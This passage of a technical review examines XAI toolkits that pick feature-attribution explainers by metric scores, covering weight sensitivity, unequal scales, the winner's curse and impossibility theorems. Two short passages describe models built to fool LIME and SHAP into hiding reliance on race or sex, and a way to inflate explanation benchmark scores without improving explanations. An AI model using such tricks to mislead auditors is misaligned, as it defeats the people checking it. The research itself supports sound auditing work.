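PnPXAI's main case is a ResNet-50 trained to detect tumours in single slices of liver CT scans. Kim and colleagues tuned 14 explainers on it with ABPC as the objective. They compared the heatmaps, both before and after tuning, with segmentation masks that outline the liver and its tumours pixel by pixel. Overlap with the masks improved for most explainers. LIME and Kernel SHAP gained the most, and the setting that mattered most for both was how they group pixels into patches.

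Kim and colleagues' published experiment code measures overlap in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the top-scoring k pixels that fall inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask.

Measuring overlap with the masks is a better test of the tuned heatmaps than repeating ABPC, because the search did not use the masks. If tuning had only fitted the heatmaps to quirks of the deletion test, there would be no particular reason for the overlap to rise.

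But part of the gain may come from the shape of the patches. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value. Suppose half of a patch's pixels lie inside the liver and half outside, and the model uses only the liver half. Half of the patch's attribution then counts as misplaced. Patches that follow the liver's edge would put all of it inside the mask, but the heatmap would show nothing new about which organ the model relies on. A sharper heatmap is a real improvement, but a smaller one than correcting a heatmap that highlighted the wrong region.

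Kim and colleagues also counted healthy liver as correct, which makes the test lenient. Suppose the liver fills 20% of a slice and the tumour 1%. A heatmap that marks only healthy liver has a mass accuracy of 100%. A heatmap with the same value everywhere scores 20%, but would score 1% if the mask covered only the tumour. The wider mask has some justification, since a network may well detect a tumour by its contrast with the tissue around it. However, with this mask the test can show only whether a heatmap highlights the liver, which is a large organ in a predictable place.

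The sample is also small. The published script analyses one slice at a time, and the best settings for one slice may help little on another.

### What overlap with a mask can show

Overlap can be high because the model relies on the marked area and the explainer shows this correctly, or because the explainer highlights that area regardless of what the model uses. In the liver case the model stayed the same, so any rise in overlap came from the explainers. The rise does not show that they became more faithful, because nobody knows what the model relies on. If it relies partly on something outside the liver, a more faithful heatmap should overlap less.

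Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, kept the explainer fixed and changed the model. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumour apart, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one version normally and the other with an extra term that pushes the Grad-CAM maps of an image and its flipped or cropped copy to agree. They did not use the tumour masks to train either version.

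| Average over five test splits | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Heatmap's highest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

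Both measures of overlap improved, so anyone who had looked only at the masks would have reported better explanations. Of the three faithfulness scores, however, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The evidence is limited to one dataset, one explainer and one random seed. Deletion scores from two different networks also depend on how each network reacts to damaged images.

Both networks classify more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet less than 6% of the attribution falls on the tumour. Grad-CAM may be misidentifying what the networks use, or the networks may be relying on cues outside the tumour. Earlier work on this dataset found that such cues, including which slices the dataset's makers selected, can predict the type of tumour. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is correct, and measuring overlap between the attribution and the tumour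 cannot distinguish between them.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which also deals with medical images, treats overlap with a mask as a measure of plausibility. For reference, it includes a heatmap with everything outside the mask set to zero, an edit that requires the mask but no information about the model. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise warns that an attribution can match a mask perfectly and still be unfaithful.

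### Kidney injury and known biomarkers

In PnPXAI's other medical case, a network predicts acute kidney injury from 79 columns of hospital data. A row of numbers has no mask, so Kim and colleagues checked whether the columns the explainers ranked highest were known biomarkers of kidney injury. They treat a match as verifying "the model's correctness".

However, the best-known biomarker, creatinine, is also used to make the diagnosis. Healthy kidneys clear this by-product of muscle metabolism from the blood, so its concentration rises when they fail. Gille et al. (2025) explain in *Multivariable Serum Creatinine Forecasting for Acute Kidney Injury Detection* that a rise in creatinine is one of the criteria for acute kidney injury in the widely used KDIGO classification. The review *Impaired fatty acid metabolism in AKI* notes that these criteria are still the standard and that meeting one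 of them is enough for a diagnosis. If the training labels follow these criteria, a model that puts creatinine first has partly reproduced the rule doctors used to assign the labels. An "explainer" that ignored the model and ranked the columns by their correlation with the diagnosis would do the same.

Two of the biomarkers, creatinine and the kidneys' filtration rate, also carry much of the same information because, as Gille et al. point out, doctors estimate the filtration rate from creatinine. If a network relies entirely on creatinine and an explainer attributes the prediction to the filtration rate, the explainer is wrong but still passes the test, because both are known biomarkers.

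The kidney case supports the claim that, if the explainers are faithful, the model uses sensible inputs. That is useful to a hospital, but an automatic toolkit needs evidence that the explainers are faithful.

Neither medical case compares PnPXAI with another toolkit. Later experiment code from Kim and colleagues sets up a comparison with Captum, OmniXAI, OpenXAI and AutoXAI, using two models that classify about 6,500 wines as good or bad. The code scores the explanations on faithfulness, complexity and a composite of the two. Judging by AutoXAI's results, the weight given to each part of the composite could matter a good deal.

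### How much AutoXAI's winner depends on the weights

AutoXAI's diabetes example uses an invented physician with invented weights, and under those weights LIME with one feature narrowly beats LIME with three. Cugny and colleagues do not report the weights at which the winner changes, but their formula and the six published rows of the ranking are enough to calculate them. The table changes one weight at a time and keeps the other two as published.

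| Weight changed | One feature wins | Three features win | Five features win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of features (published: 0.5) | Above 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.48 | Below 0.22 |
| Infidelity (published: 2) | Below 2.07 | 2.07 to 4.21 | Above 4.21 |
| Robustness (published: 1) | Above 0.54 | Below 0.54 | Never |

A physician who cared about infidelity 2.1 times as much as robustness, rather than twice as much, would get a different explanation.

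The choice between LIME and Kernel SHAP is much steadier. At each size, LIME scores better than SHAP on robustness and infidelity, and the two tie on the number of features, so LIME ranks first with any positive weights. This does not show that LIME is more faithful, because AutoXAI's infidelity metric uses noise, which favours LIME's slopes over Shapley values. Users cannot correct for that by adjusting the weights.

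Cugny and colleagues ran the same comparison on a second diabetes dataset, where a network classifies patients from eight measurements. LIME with one feature wins there too. Weights affect the choice only when candidates trade one quality against another, and LIME with one feature leads or ties every other published row on all three scores, so no change of weights would put another ahead of it.

In this second ranking, LIME's fidelity score falls as features are added, from 1.435 with one feature to 0.117 with three and −0.481 with five. On the first dataset, it rose with each added feature. The paper does not discuss the reversal. One possible reason is that a shorter explanation tends to predict smaller changes in the classifier's output. If noise hardly changes that output, predicting almost no change is accurate, and even an empty explanation would score very well.

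In the spam example, the candidates are algorithms that pick typical messages from the ones the filter got wrong. K-medoids sorts the messages into groups and takes the most central one from each, while MMD-critic picks a set that resembles the whole collection statistically. The invented security manager gives a weight of 2 to how well the selection represents the data, 1 to its diversity and 2 to having few messages. K-medoids with 16 messages wins. A small increase in the last weight produces two other winners, as a recalculation from the published scores shows:

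| Candidate | Weight 2 (published) | Weight 2.2 | Weight 2.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-medoids, 16 messages | **0.483** | 0.463 | 0.443 |
| MMD-critic, 13 messages | 0.466 | **0.468** | 0.470 |
| MMD-critic, 5 messages | 0.367 | 0.429 | **0.490** |

With equal weights on all three qualities, the winner is MMD-critic with 13 messages.

Some candidates can never rank first under a weighted sum. A third algorithm, Protodash, has an 11-message entry with decent scores on all three measures, and no other published row beats it on all of them. Yet for any choice of weights, at least one other row has a higher total. This is because a weighted sum always picks from the outer edge of the set of candidates, and this entry lies just inside. A user who wanted this reasonable all-round selection could not get it by adjusting the weights and would have to look further down the ranking.

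Cugny and colleagues warn that too few example messages can leave out the rarer kinds of mistake, and that an explanation with few features can hide a bias in the model. Both diabetes rankings put a one-feature explanation first. Suppose a model relied mainly on blood pressure and secondly on a patient's sex. The top-ranked explanation would omit the model's use of sex, which is what an auditor would want to know.

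### What the shortcuts cost

AutoXAI saves time by stopping a metric's calculation early, which usually means the metric is calculated from fewer patients, and by sharing intermediate results between candidates. Cugny and colleagues measured the effect of each shortcut on the first diabetes dataset, using LIME at its default settings on a laptop. Higher scores are better, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

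| | Robustness: seconds | Robustness: score | Infidelity: seconds | Infidelity: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shortcuts | 488.0 | −70.67 ± 0.64 | 11.84 | −5.29 ± 0.06 |
| Early stopping | 17.5 | −67.41 ± 3.26 | 0.46 | −5.00 ± 0.78 |
| Information sharing | 34.2 | −69.22 ± 2.24 | 9.32 | −5.40 ± 0.12 |
| Both | 1.2 | −67.62 ± 3.12 | 0.35 | −5.48 ± 0.60 |

Without the two shortcuts, 25 rounds of search would take more than three hours for robustness alone; with both, they take half a minute. But the shortcuts also increased the spread of the robustness scores almost fivefold and that of the infidelity scores tenfold.

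This matters more when the candidates' scores are close. Suppose one explainer's true robustness score is 2 points better than another's, and the errors are independent and roughly normal. A single measurement of each would put them in the wrong order about 1% of the time if the standard deviation were 0.64, and about a third of the time if it were 3.12.

The shortcuts also raised the average robustness score from −70.67 to −67.62, making the same explainer look more stable than it did under the full calculation. The metric searches the neighbourhood of each patient for the point where the explanation changes most. With information sharing, AutoXAI saves time by reusing the points it found for LIME with other settings. Under the new settings, the explanation may change more at other points, in which case the score understates the instability.

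AutoXAI used both shortcuts to produce its diabetes ranking. The top two entries are 0.004 apart, and a shift of about 0.011 in one of the rescaled robustness scores would swap them. Cugny and colleagues call these timing results preliminary and do not repeat the ranking with the full calculation, so it is unclear whether the same entry would still rank first. Using the shortcuts during the search and then rescoring the few best candidates in full would fix this with little extra computation.

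### o-MEGA's unequal scales

Kriš and colleagues tested o-MEGA on the 512 pairs of posts and claims for which their annotators had marked the reason for the match. Explainers are ranked by the average of their faithfulness and plausibility scores. The two rank columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Rank by average | Rank by plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
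| Occlusion | 0.963 | 0.675 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.967 | 0.627 | 2 | 2 |
| Saliency | 0.966 | 0.621 | 3 | 3 |
| GAE (attention-based) | 0.959 | 0.615 | 4 | 4 |
| LIME | 0.962 | 0.599 | 5 | 6 |
| Feature ablation | 0.960 | 0.597 | 6 | 7 |
| Occlusion by word | 0.946 | 0.605 | 7 | 5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.952 | 0.563 | 8 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.943 | 0.516 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.935 | 0.497 | 10 | 10 |
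| Conservative LRP | 0.927 | 0.354 | 11 | 11 |

Faithfulness scores range from 0.927 to 0.967, while plausibility scores range from 0.354 to 0.675, a spread eight times as wide. An equal-weight average therefore ranks the methods mostly by plausibility, and dropping faithfulness would only move occlusion by word from seventh place to fifth. For both scores to have the same influence over their observed ranges, faithfulness would need about 89% of the weight.

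Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at noisy points between a baseline and the input, has the highest faithfulness score. On these figures, it overtakes occlusion only when faithfulness gets more than about 92% of the weight. If a toolkit first rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1, that threshold would drop to about 60%. Occlusion wins at equal weights either way, but a user who set faithfulness to 70% to prioritize it would get a different explainer depending on a rescaling step they never see.

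Kriš and colleagues conclude from the table that most of the methods capture the model's behaviour well and differ mainly in how easily people can understand them. That may be true, but the scores would look the same if the faithfulness metric distinguished poorly between explanations. The table has no row for a random ordering of the words, which would help to decide. A score of 0.93 would be good if random attributions scored 0.5, but little evidence of faithfulness if they scored 0.92.

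Occlusion may also lead in plausibility partly because it gives neighbouring words similar scores. The chosen version hides five tokens at a time and moves along one token at a time, so its windows overlap. People asked to mark the reason for a match tend to mark whole phrases, so scores spread over phrases will fit their markings better than scores concentrated on scattered words, even if the model responds to scattered words.

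### Different searches, different recommendations

Kriš and colleagues also compared search algorithms in both of o-MEGA's modes. The first mode uses a single weighted total, and the second keeps the objectives separate. Only the second includes NSGA-II and NSGA-III, evolutionary algorithms that combine and mutate the better candidates.

| Mode | Search | Trials | Repeated trials | Hours | Recommended explainer |
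| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single total | Exhaustive | 35 | 0 | 1.11 | Saliency |
| Single total | Gaussian process | 14 | 1 | 0.67 | Saliency |
| Single total | TPE | 14 | 4 | 0.38 | Saliency |
| Separate objectives | Exhaustive | 35 | 0 | 1.12 | Occlusion |
| Separate objectives | TPE | 14 | 5 | 0.34 | Occlusion |
| Separate objectives | NSGA-II | 14 | 7 | 0.26 | Saliency |
| Separate objectives | NSGA-III | 14 | 7 | 0.26 | Saliency |

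These tests give some support to recommending TPE as the default. In both modes, TPE chose the same explainer as the exhaustive search and took about a third as long. The NSGA searches probably failed because half of their 14 trials repeated earlier ones, so each search tried only seven different candidates.

The disagreement between the two exhaustive searches is harder to explain, because an exhaustive search cannot miss a candidate by chance. With separate objectives, the search found a version of occlusion that scored 0.957 on faithfulness and 0.646 on plausibility. These scores average about 0.80, higher than the 0.784 of the Saliency explanation that won when the objectives were combined. If both searches had covered the same candidates on the same data with equal weights, the combined search should have found occlusion too. Something else must have differed, perhaps the data, the weights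 or the list of explainers, but the paper does not specify what.

Saliency (another name for the plain gradient) is also a surprising recommendation given the main results. Gradient SHAP scores higher there on both faithfulness and plausibility, though only by 0.001 and 0.006, so no weighting of those scores would put Saliency first. A user who received this recommendation from o-MEGA could not tell that another search, or the same search in another mode, recommends something else.

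### Who should set the weights

Cugny and colleagues make a good case for letting users set the weights, since how much each property matters is subjective and depends on the situation. The physician in their example needs faithful explanations because the decisions are serious, stable ones because blood measurements are noisy, and short ones because time is scarce. A researcher debugging the same network might be willing to read all ten features. Neither can settle how much each property matters from a published benchmark, which used someone else's data and model and, usually, explainers at their default settings. Kriš and colleagues likewise let the user decide whether to favour faithfulness or plausibility.

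More recently, *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) also takes the view that no trade-off between the metrics is the correct one and that the weights represent what the user wants. The paper deals with graph neural networks, which make predictions about things like molecules, and explains a prediction by selecting a limited number of the graph's connections. Its three weights add up to 1 and determine a point on the surface of possible trade-offs.

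A slider works well for trading brevity against stability, because a user who prefers a short explanation isn't making a mistake. Faithfulness is different, because few people who ask why a model made a decision would knowingly accept a wrong answer that reads better. Someone also has to decide which test of faithfulness the weight applies to. A slider cannot justify that decision, which Shanklin and colleagues argue "is not a neutral measurement choice" and needs a justification.

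Users also need to know how their weights affect the result, and the scores from both toolkits show that this is hard to guess. Equal weights in o-MEGA gave plausibility eight times the influence of faithfulness, and in AutoXAI's spam example the difference between a weight of 2 and one of 2.2 changed which algorithm was selected. AutoXAI already helps somewhat by showing the physician explanations of several sizes. It could also list the weights at which the top-ranked option changes, which would take almost no extra computation because it has already calculated the scores.

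## Formal limits on choosing an explainer by its score

Better engineering could fix many of the problems in the toolkits' own tests, such as unequal scales and searches that are too short. Other limits would remain even if a toolkit tried every setting of every explainer, because they come from the metric, the attribution or the act of choosing the explainer with the best score.

### Every metric has its own best explainer

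Rawal and colleagues consider metrics that test how well an attribution predicts the model's output near the input. Let m be the model, x the input and I the attribution. For a nearby point n, the attribution predicts the output

m(x) + I · (n − x)

and the metric adds up the errors of these predictions over a chosen neighbourhood of x. Now define an explainer that returns, for every input, whichever I makes the total error smallest. No other explainer can beat it on this metric.

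The top-scoring explainer is often a familiar method. If the metric uses squared error and Gaussian noise, the top scorer is a version of LIME that perturbs the raw feature values, and it approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the metric switches features between their actual and average values, with suitable weights, the top scorer is SHAP. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) had already derived a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity, which amounts to a linear regression of the output changes on the perturbations.

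The effect appears even in a one-feature model, f = x². At x = 1, the gradient is 2, but the Shapley value with a baseline of 0 is 1, because the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Attribution | Mean squared error, Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) | Squared error, feature set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (gradient) | **0.19** | 1 |
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.44 | **0** |

Both attributions are correct, and whoever picks the metric also picks the winner.

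This argument doesn't apply to ABPC, PnPXAI's default objective, because ABPC uses only the order of the features. But a finite set of features has finitely many orders, so one of them must score highest. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched directly for the order that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of selected words. This is the average gap per step that ABPC measures, except that they delete words instead of replacing them with a baseline.

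One study used beam search to explain a classifier of movie reviews, whose sentences average 19 words, too many to try every possible order. The search tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats until all the words are ranked. It scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the five standard explainers, and 0.006 for a random order. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step still scored 0.697 and took less than a tenth of LIME's running time.

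A toolkit that maximizes ABPC over fourteen explainers therefore performs a restricted version of this search. If ABPC measured quality, the toolkit would not need the explainers. The usual reason for keeping them is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize it. Zhou and Shah tested for this problem by scoring the same explanations on four other metrics. The beam search came first on one (the share of words that must be removed before the decision flips), close behind the leaders on another, and third on a rank correlation. On the fourth, a random order beat every explainer, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the metric. Direct optimization thus did less damage than feared, at least for one classifier. But all four metrics also rely on deleting or restoring words, so they would probably miss any fault caused by deletion itself.

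Zhou and Shah also make the reverse argument, that every explainer, however poor, comes first on some metric. For any explainer, one can define a metric that scores explanations by how close they are to that explainer's output.

Rawal and colleagues tested two common metrics, PGI and PGU, on ten models built to mislead explanation methods. PGI perturbs the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes, and PGU does the same with the unimportant features. Each model bases its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but an adversarial method makes LIME or SHAP attribute them to a harmless decoy feature. A good metric should score an explanation that names the protected attribute above one that names a decoy. PGI failed on three models and PGU on seven. Rawal and colleagues conclude that the metrics are vulnerable to the same adversarial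 methods as LIME and SHAP because they closely resemble them. The pattern of failures fits this explanation only loosely. PGI's formula is closest to LIME's, yet it failed on one of the five models designed to fool LIME and on two of the five designed to fool SHAP.

### No explainer fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular explainers all fit a linear model to the original model over some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and in what the linear model has to match.

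| Explainer | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a LIME variant) | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | The input scaled by factors just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Features switched on or off, with different weights | Outputs |
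| Occlusion | Features switched one at a time | Outputs |

The no-free-lunch theorem for linear explanations starts from the distance d between the model being explained and the set of linear models. Each linear model has a largest error across all inputs, and d is the smallest of these. Any linear explanation therefore has an error of at least d at some input. The explanation fails in any neighbourhood that includes that input, however well it fits the neighbourhood it was built for.

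For f = x² between 0 and 2, the best straight line is 2x − 0.5, which has a maximum error of 0.5, so d = 0.5. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2x − 1, which is exact at x = 1 but off by 1 at both ends. The line through the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 is off by 2 at x = 2.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, which may be one that no user cares about. It doesn't show that all explainers are equally good on average, or that no single explainer could perform best on every neighbourhood that matters in some application. Linear models are an exception, since d is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The framework covers eight explainers, including six of the fourteen that PnPXAI offers, but excludes several others, such as Grad-CAM and FullGrad.

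The effect still appears between ordinary neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained 100 predictions. They then disturbed the features that each explainer ranked lowest, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. They found the same split on home-equity loan data and with other models. Picard and colleagues proved a similar reversal for linear models, so the reversal does not require a complicated model.

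Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer without a score, by testing whether it returns the weights of a linear model. On continuous data, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test. Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and the on/off version of LIME instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. That product is the right number for someone who wants to know how much a feature added compared with zero. The test is a useful sanity check for users who want slopes, but it gives other users no reason to switch explainers.

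### Different models with the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a large class of explainers, in the worst case a user can conclude nothing from an attribution about how the model behaves near the input. This holds even if a toolkit has found the attribution that scores best on its metric.

The class consists of explainers that are both complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust these methods.

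The following three models each use one feature, say an applicant's income, with a baseline of 0. The applicant's income is 5, and each model's output is linear between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Attribution at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0, which is zero for all three models. Yet a higher income would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because the function for income can be one term in a larger sum without changing income's attribution.

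Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always build such models under two conditions. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, as 0 is outside a small interval around 5. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions with kinks like these, and standard neural networks easily are. Now take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Its sensitivity is the chance that it recognizes the second kind, and its specificity is the chance that it recognizes the first, each for the model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

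specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which a coin toss also achieves. The rule fails whether the user wants to know which way to change a feature or whether the model reacts to it at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem does not show that the conclusion was false, only that it does not follow.

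Trained models may rarely be as awkward as A and B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the image datasets. Their theory predicts part of this, since the gradient always gives the right answer in a small enough neighbourhood. In the example, the gradient would be 1, −1 and 0, but it would not reveal the kink at 4.

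A score can add information that the attribution lacks, because the metric also runs the model. If a metric adds slight noise to the income of 5, the zero attribution will fit model C perfectly and models A and B badly. A deletion test with baseline 0 compares only the outputs at 5 and 0, so it gives all three models the same score. A toolkit that uses the noise metric can therefore alert users to the bad fit, while one that uses this deletion test cannot.

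*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader negative result. It calls an explanation informative if the models that could have produced it form a less complex set than the models considered possible beforehand, where complexity is roughly how well the set can fit random labels. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative under extra assumptions, such as small gradients and little curvature for differentiable functions, or limited depth for trees. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input. PnPXAI's Sensitivity metric checks eight noisy copies of the input, which provides some evidence that the explanation holds nearby but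 is far from a guarantee.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the concrete question and test it on the model. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, one can simply try many values of it. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a range δ. They give the chance of detecting it with n random evaluations as

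1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may interact. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a chance above 90%. That sounds like a lot, but AutoXAI's LIME explanations took thousands of samples each, so a search that tries a handful of them costs as much. The harder requirement is having a question. Someone who does not yet suspect the watermark has no reason to test it, and a heatmap may be what first draws attention to it.

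### Why the winning score is too high

Metrics that use random perturbations or a sample of inputs also give noisy scores, and picking the highest score favours explainers whose scores were raised by noise. Suppose k explainers are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by κ·s, where κ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

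| Number of explainers | Expected excess of the winning score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 s |
| 14 | 1.70 s |
| 100 | 2.51 s |

If fourteen explainers were equally stable, noise in AutoXAI's robustness score would make the best-scoring one look about 1.1 points too stable with the full calculation (s = 0.64) and about 5.3 points too stable with both shortcuts (s = 3.12).

In practice some explainers are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that if true quality is also normally distributed across candidates, with standard deviation t, the expected excess is κ·s²/√(t² + s²). The table applies this formula to fourteen explainers.

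| Spread of true quality | Winner's true advantage over the average explainer | Excess in the winner's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t = 0 | 0 | 1.7 s |
| t = s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| t = 3s | 4.8 s | 0.5 s |

Choosing an explainer by its score works well when the differences between scores are large compared with the noise. Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, show the same pattern. The upward bias in the winner's estimate was largest with small samples and near-ties, and small when one option was clearly better. Some statistical corrections went too far in near-ties and made the winner look worse than it was.

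The calculation assumes independent noise, but an optimizer's trials have correlated noise. A hundred versions of LIME with similar settings will produce similar scores, so the excess will be below 2.51 s. Errors that affect all candidates equally don't change which one wins, which is another reason to reuse perturbed inputs, as AutoXAI does. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that allows for any dependence between the candidates.

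What counts as noise in a score also depends on what the score is used to estimate. If a toolkit computes ABPC with a fixed baseline for a single image, and the explainer involves no randomness, the winning score is exact for that image. But it is, on average, too high as an estimate of how well the same settings will work on other images.

### What a held-out check can and cannot correct

To see what a held-out check does, write the score of explainer i as

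score = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

where q is the quality the user cares about, b is the metric's consistent preference for or against that explainer, and e is noise. The winner tends to have a high e. If the toolkit scores it again on new inputs with new perturbations, the new noise has nothing to do with the choice and averages zero. The expected score is then q + b. The selection bias is gone, but b is the same as before.

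Hu and Tang measured the first part in a different setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. After repeated selection on 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The sizes of these errors may not carry over to explanations, but PnPXAI's example also tunes on only 16 images. A fresh score corrects only the reported number, so if luck decided the winner, the toolkit still presents the wrong explainer.

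Collecting more data does not remove b. For a linear model and an all-zero baseline, the plain gradient will keep losing to Integrated Gradients on deletion tests, however many images are added. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example for choosing treatments. An analyst with unlimited data from a randomized experiment fits a straight line to a response that isn't straight, then picks the treatment with the best predicted response. That treatment has zero real benefit, and splitting the data does not help because both halves produce the same wrong line.

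Detecting b requires a check with different assumptions, such as another kind of perturbation or a method like Rawal and colleagues' AXE, which uses only real data points. Two metrics that both grey out pixels may agree because they share the same flaw.

Noise and bias can also enter before a toolkit scores an explanation. Han and colleagues point out that LIME fits its linear model to a sample of perturbations and that, to their knowledge, implementations do not hold any out to check the fit. The explanation can therefore overfit the sample.

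### When the metric is what the user wants

All of this assumes that the score is a proxy for something else. Zhou and Shah reply that if someone defines quality as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there is no reason not to optimize them. In that case b is zero by definition, and the explainer built to get the best score is the right one to choose.

Choosing an explainer by its score works when the metric's perturbation is something the user could do or cares about. For example, if an editor wants to know which words to cut so that a filter accepts a post, the explainer with the best deletion score answers that question, because the metric also deletes words. A radiologist who asks why a network reported a tumour has a different question from how the network's output would change if parts of the scan were greyed out.

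Shanklin and colleagues examine how far a real setting can justify a metric, using the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. These notices must give the principal reasons for the decision, and they are also meant to show applicants where they fell short. One method the official guidance accepts is to compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Both this method and the aim of showing applicants where they fell short support a baseline close to the approval threshold. Wells Fargo's procedure allows such a baseline, but its published example uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

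The setting does not determine how to divide joint effects among factors. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in the opposite case, where either of two problems is enough for the full penalty and fixing only one changes nothing. A lender could defend either rule, but would have to explain why it suits the notice.

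Even a well-justified metric is reliable only if nobody adjusts the model to suit it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations, by altering its confidence on the partial inputs that the metrics use. This isn't a problem for a user who compares explanations of one fixed model, but it would let a vendor meet a regulator's minimum score without improving its explanations.

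## Experiments that change or tune an explainer's settings

Changing an explainer's settings can change its explanation a great deal, even when the model and the input stay the same. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was an early systematic study of this, using 1,735 photographs that four image classifiers all recognized correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary, and two were "robust", meaning trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. The researchers computed a heatmap with reference settings, changed one setting at a time, and compared the heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

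| Setting changed | Reference value | Other values | Similarity, ResNet-50 | Similarity, robust ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad: noisy copies | 50 | 100 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch width in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion: patch width in pixels | 53 | 52, 54 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LIME: random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

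(Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area whose blurring destroys the classification.)

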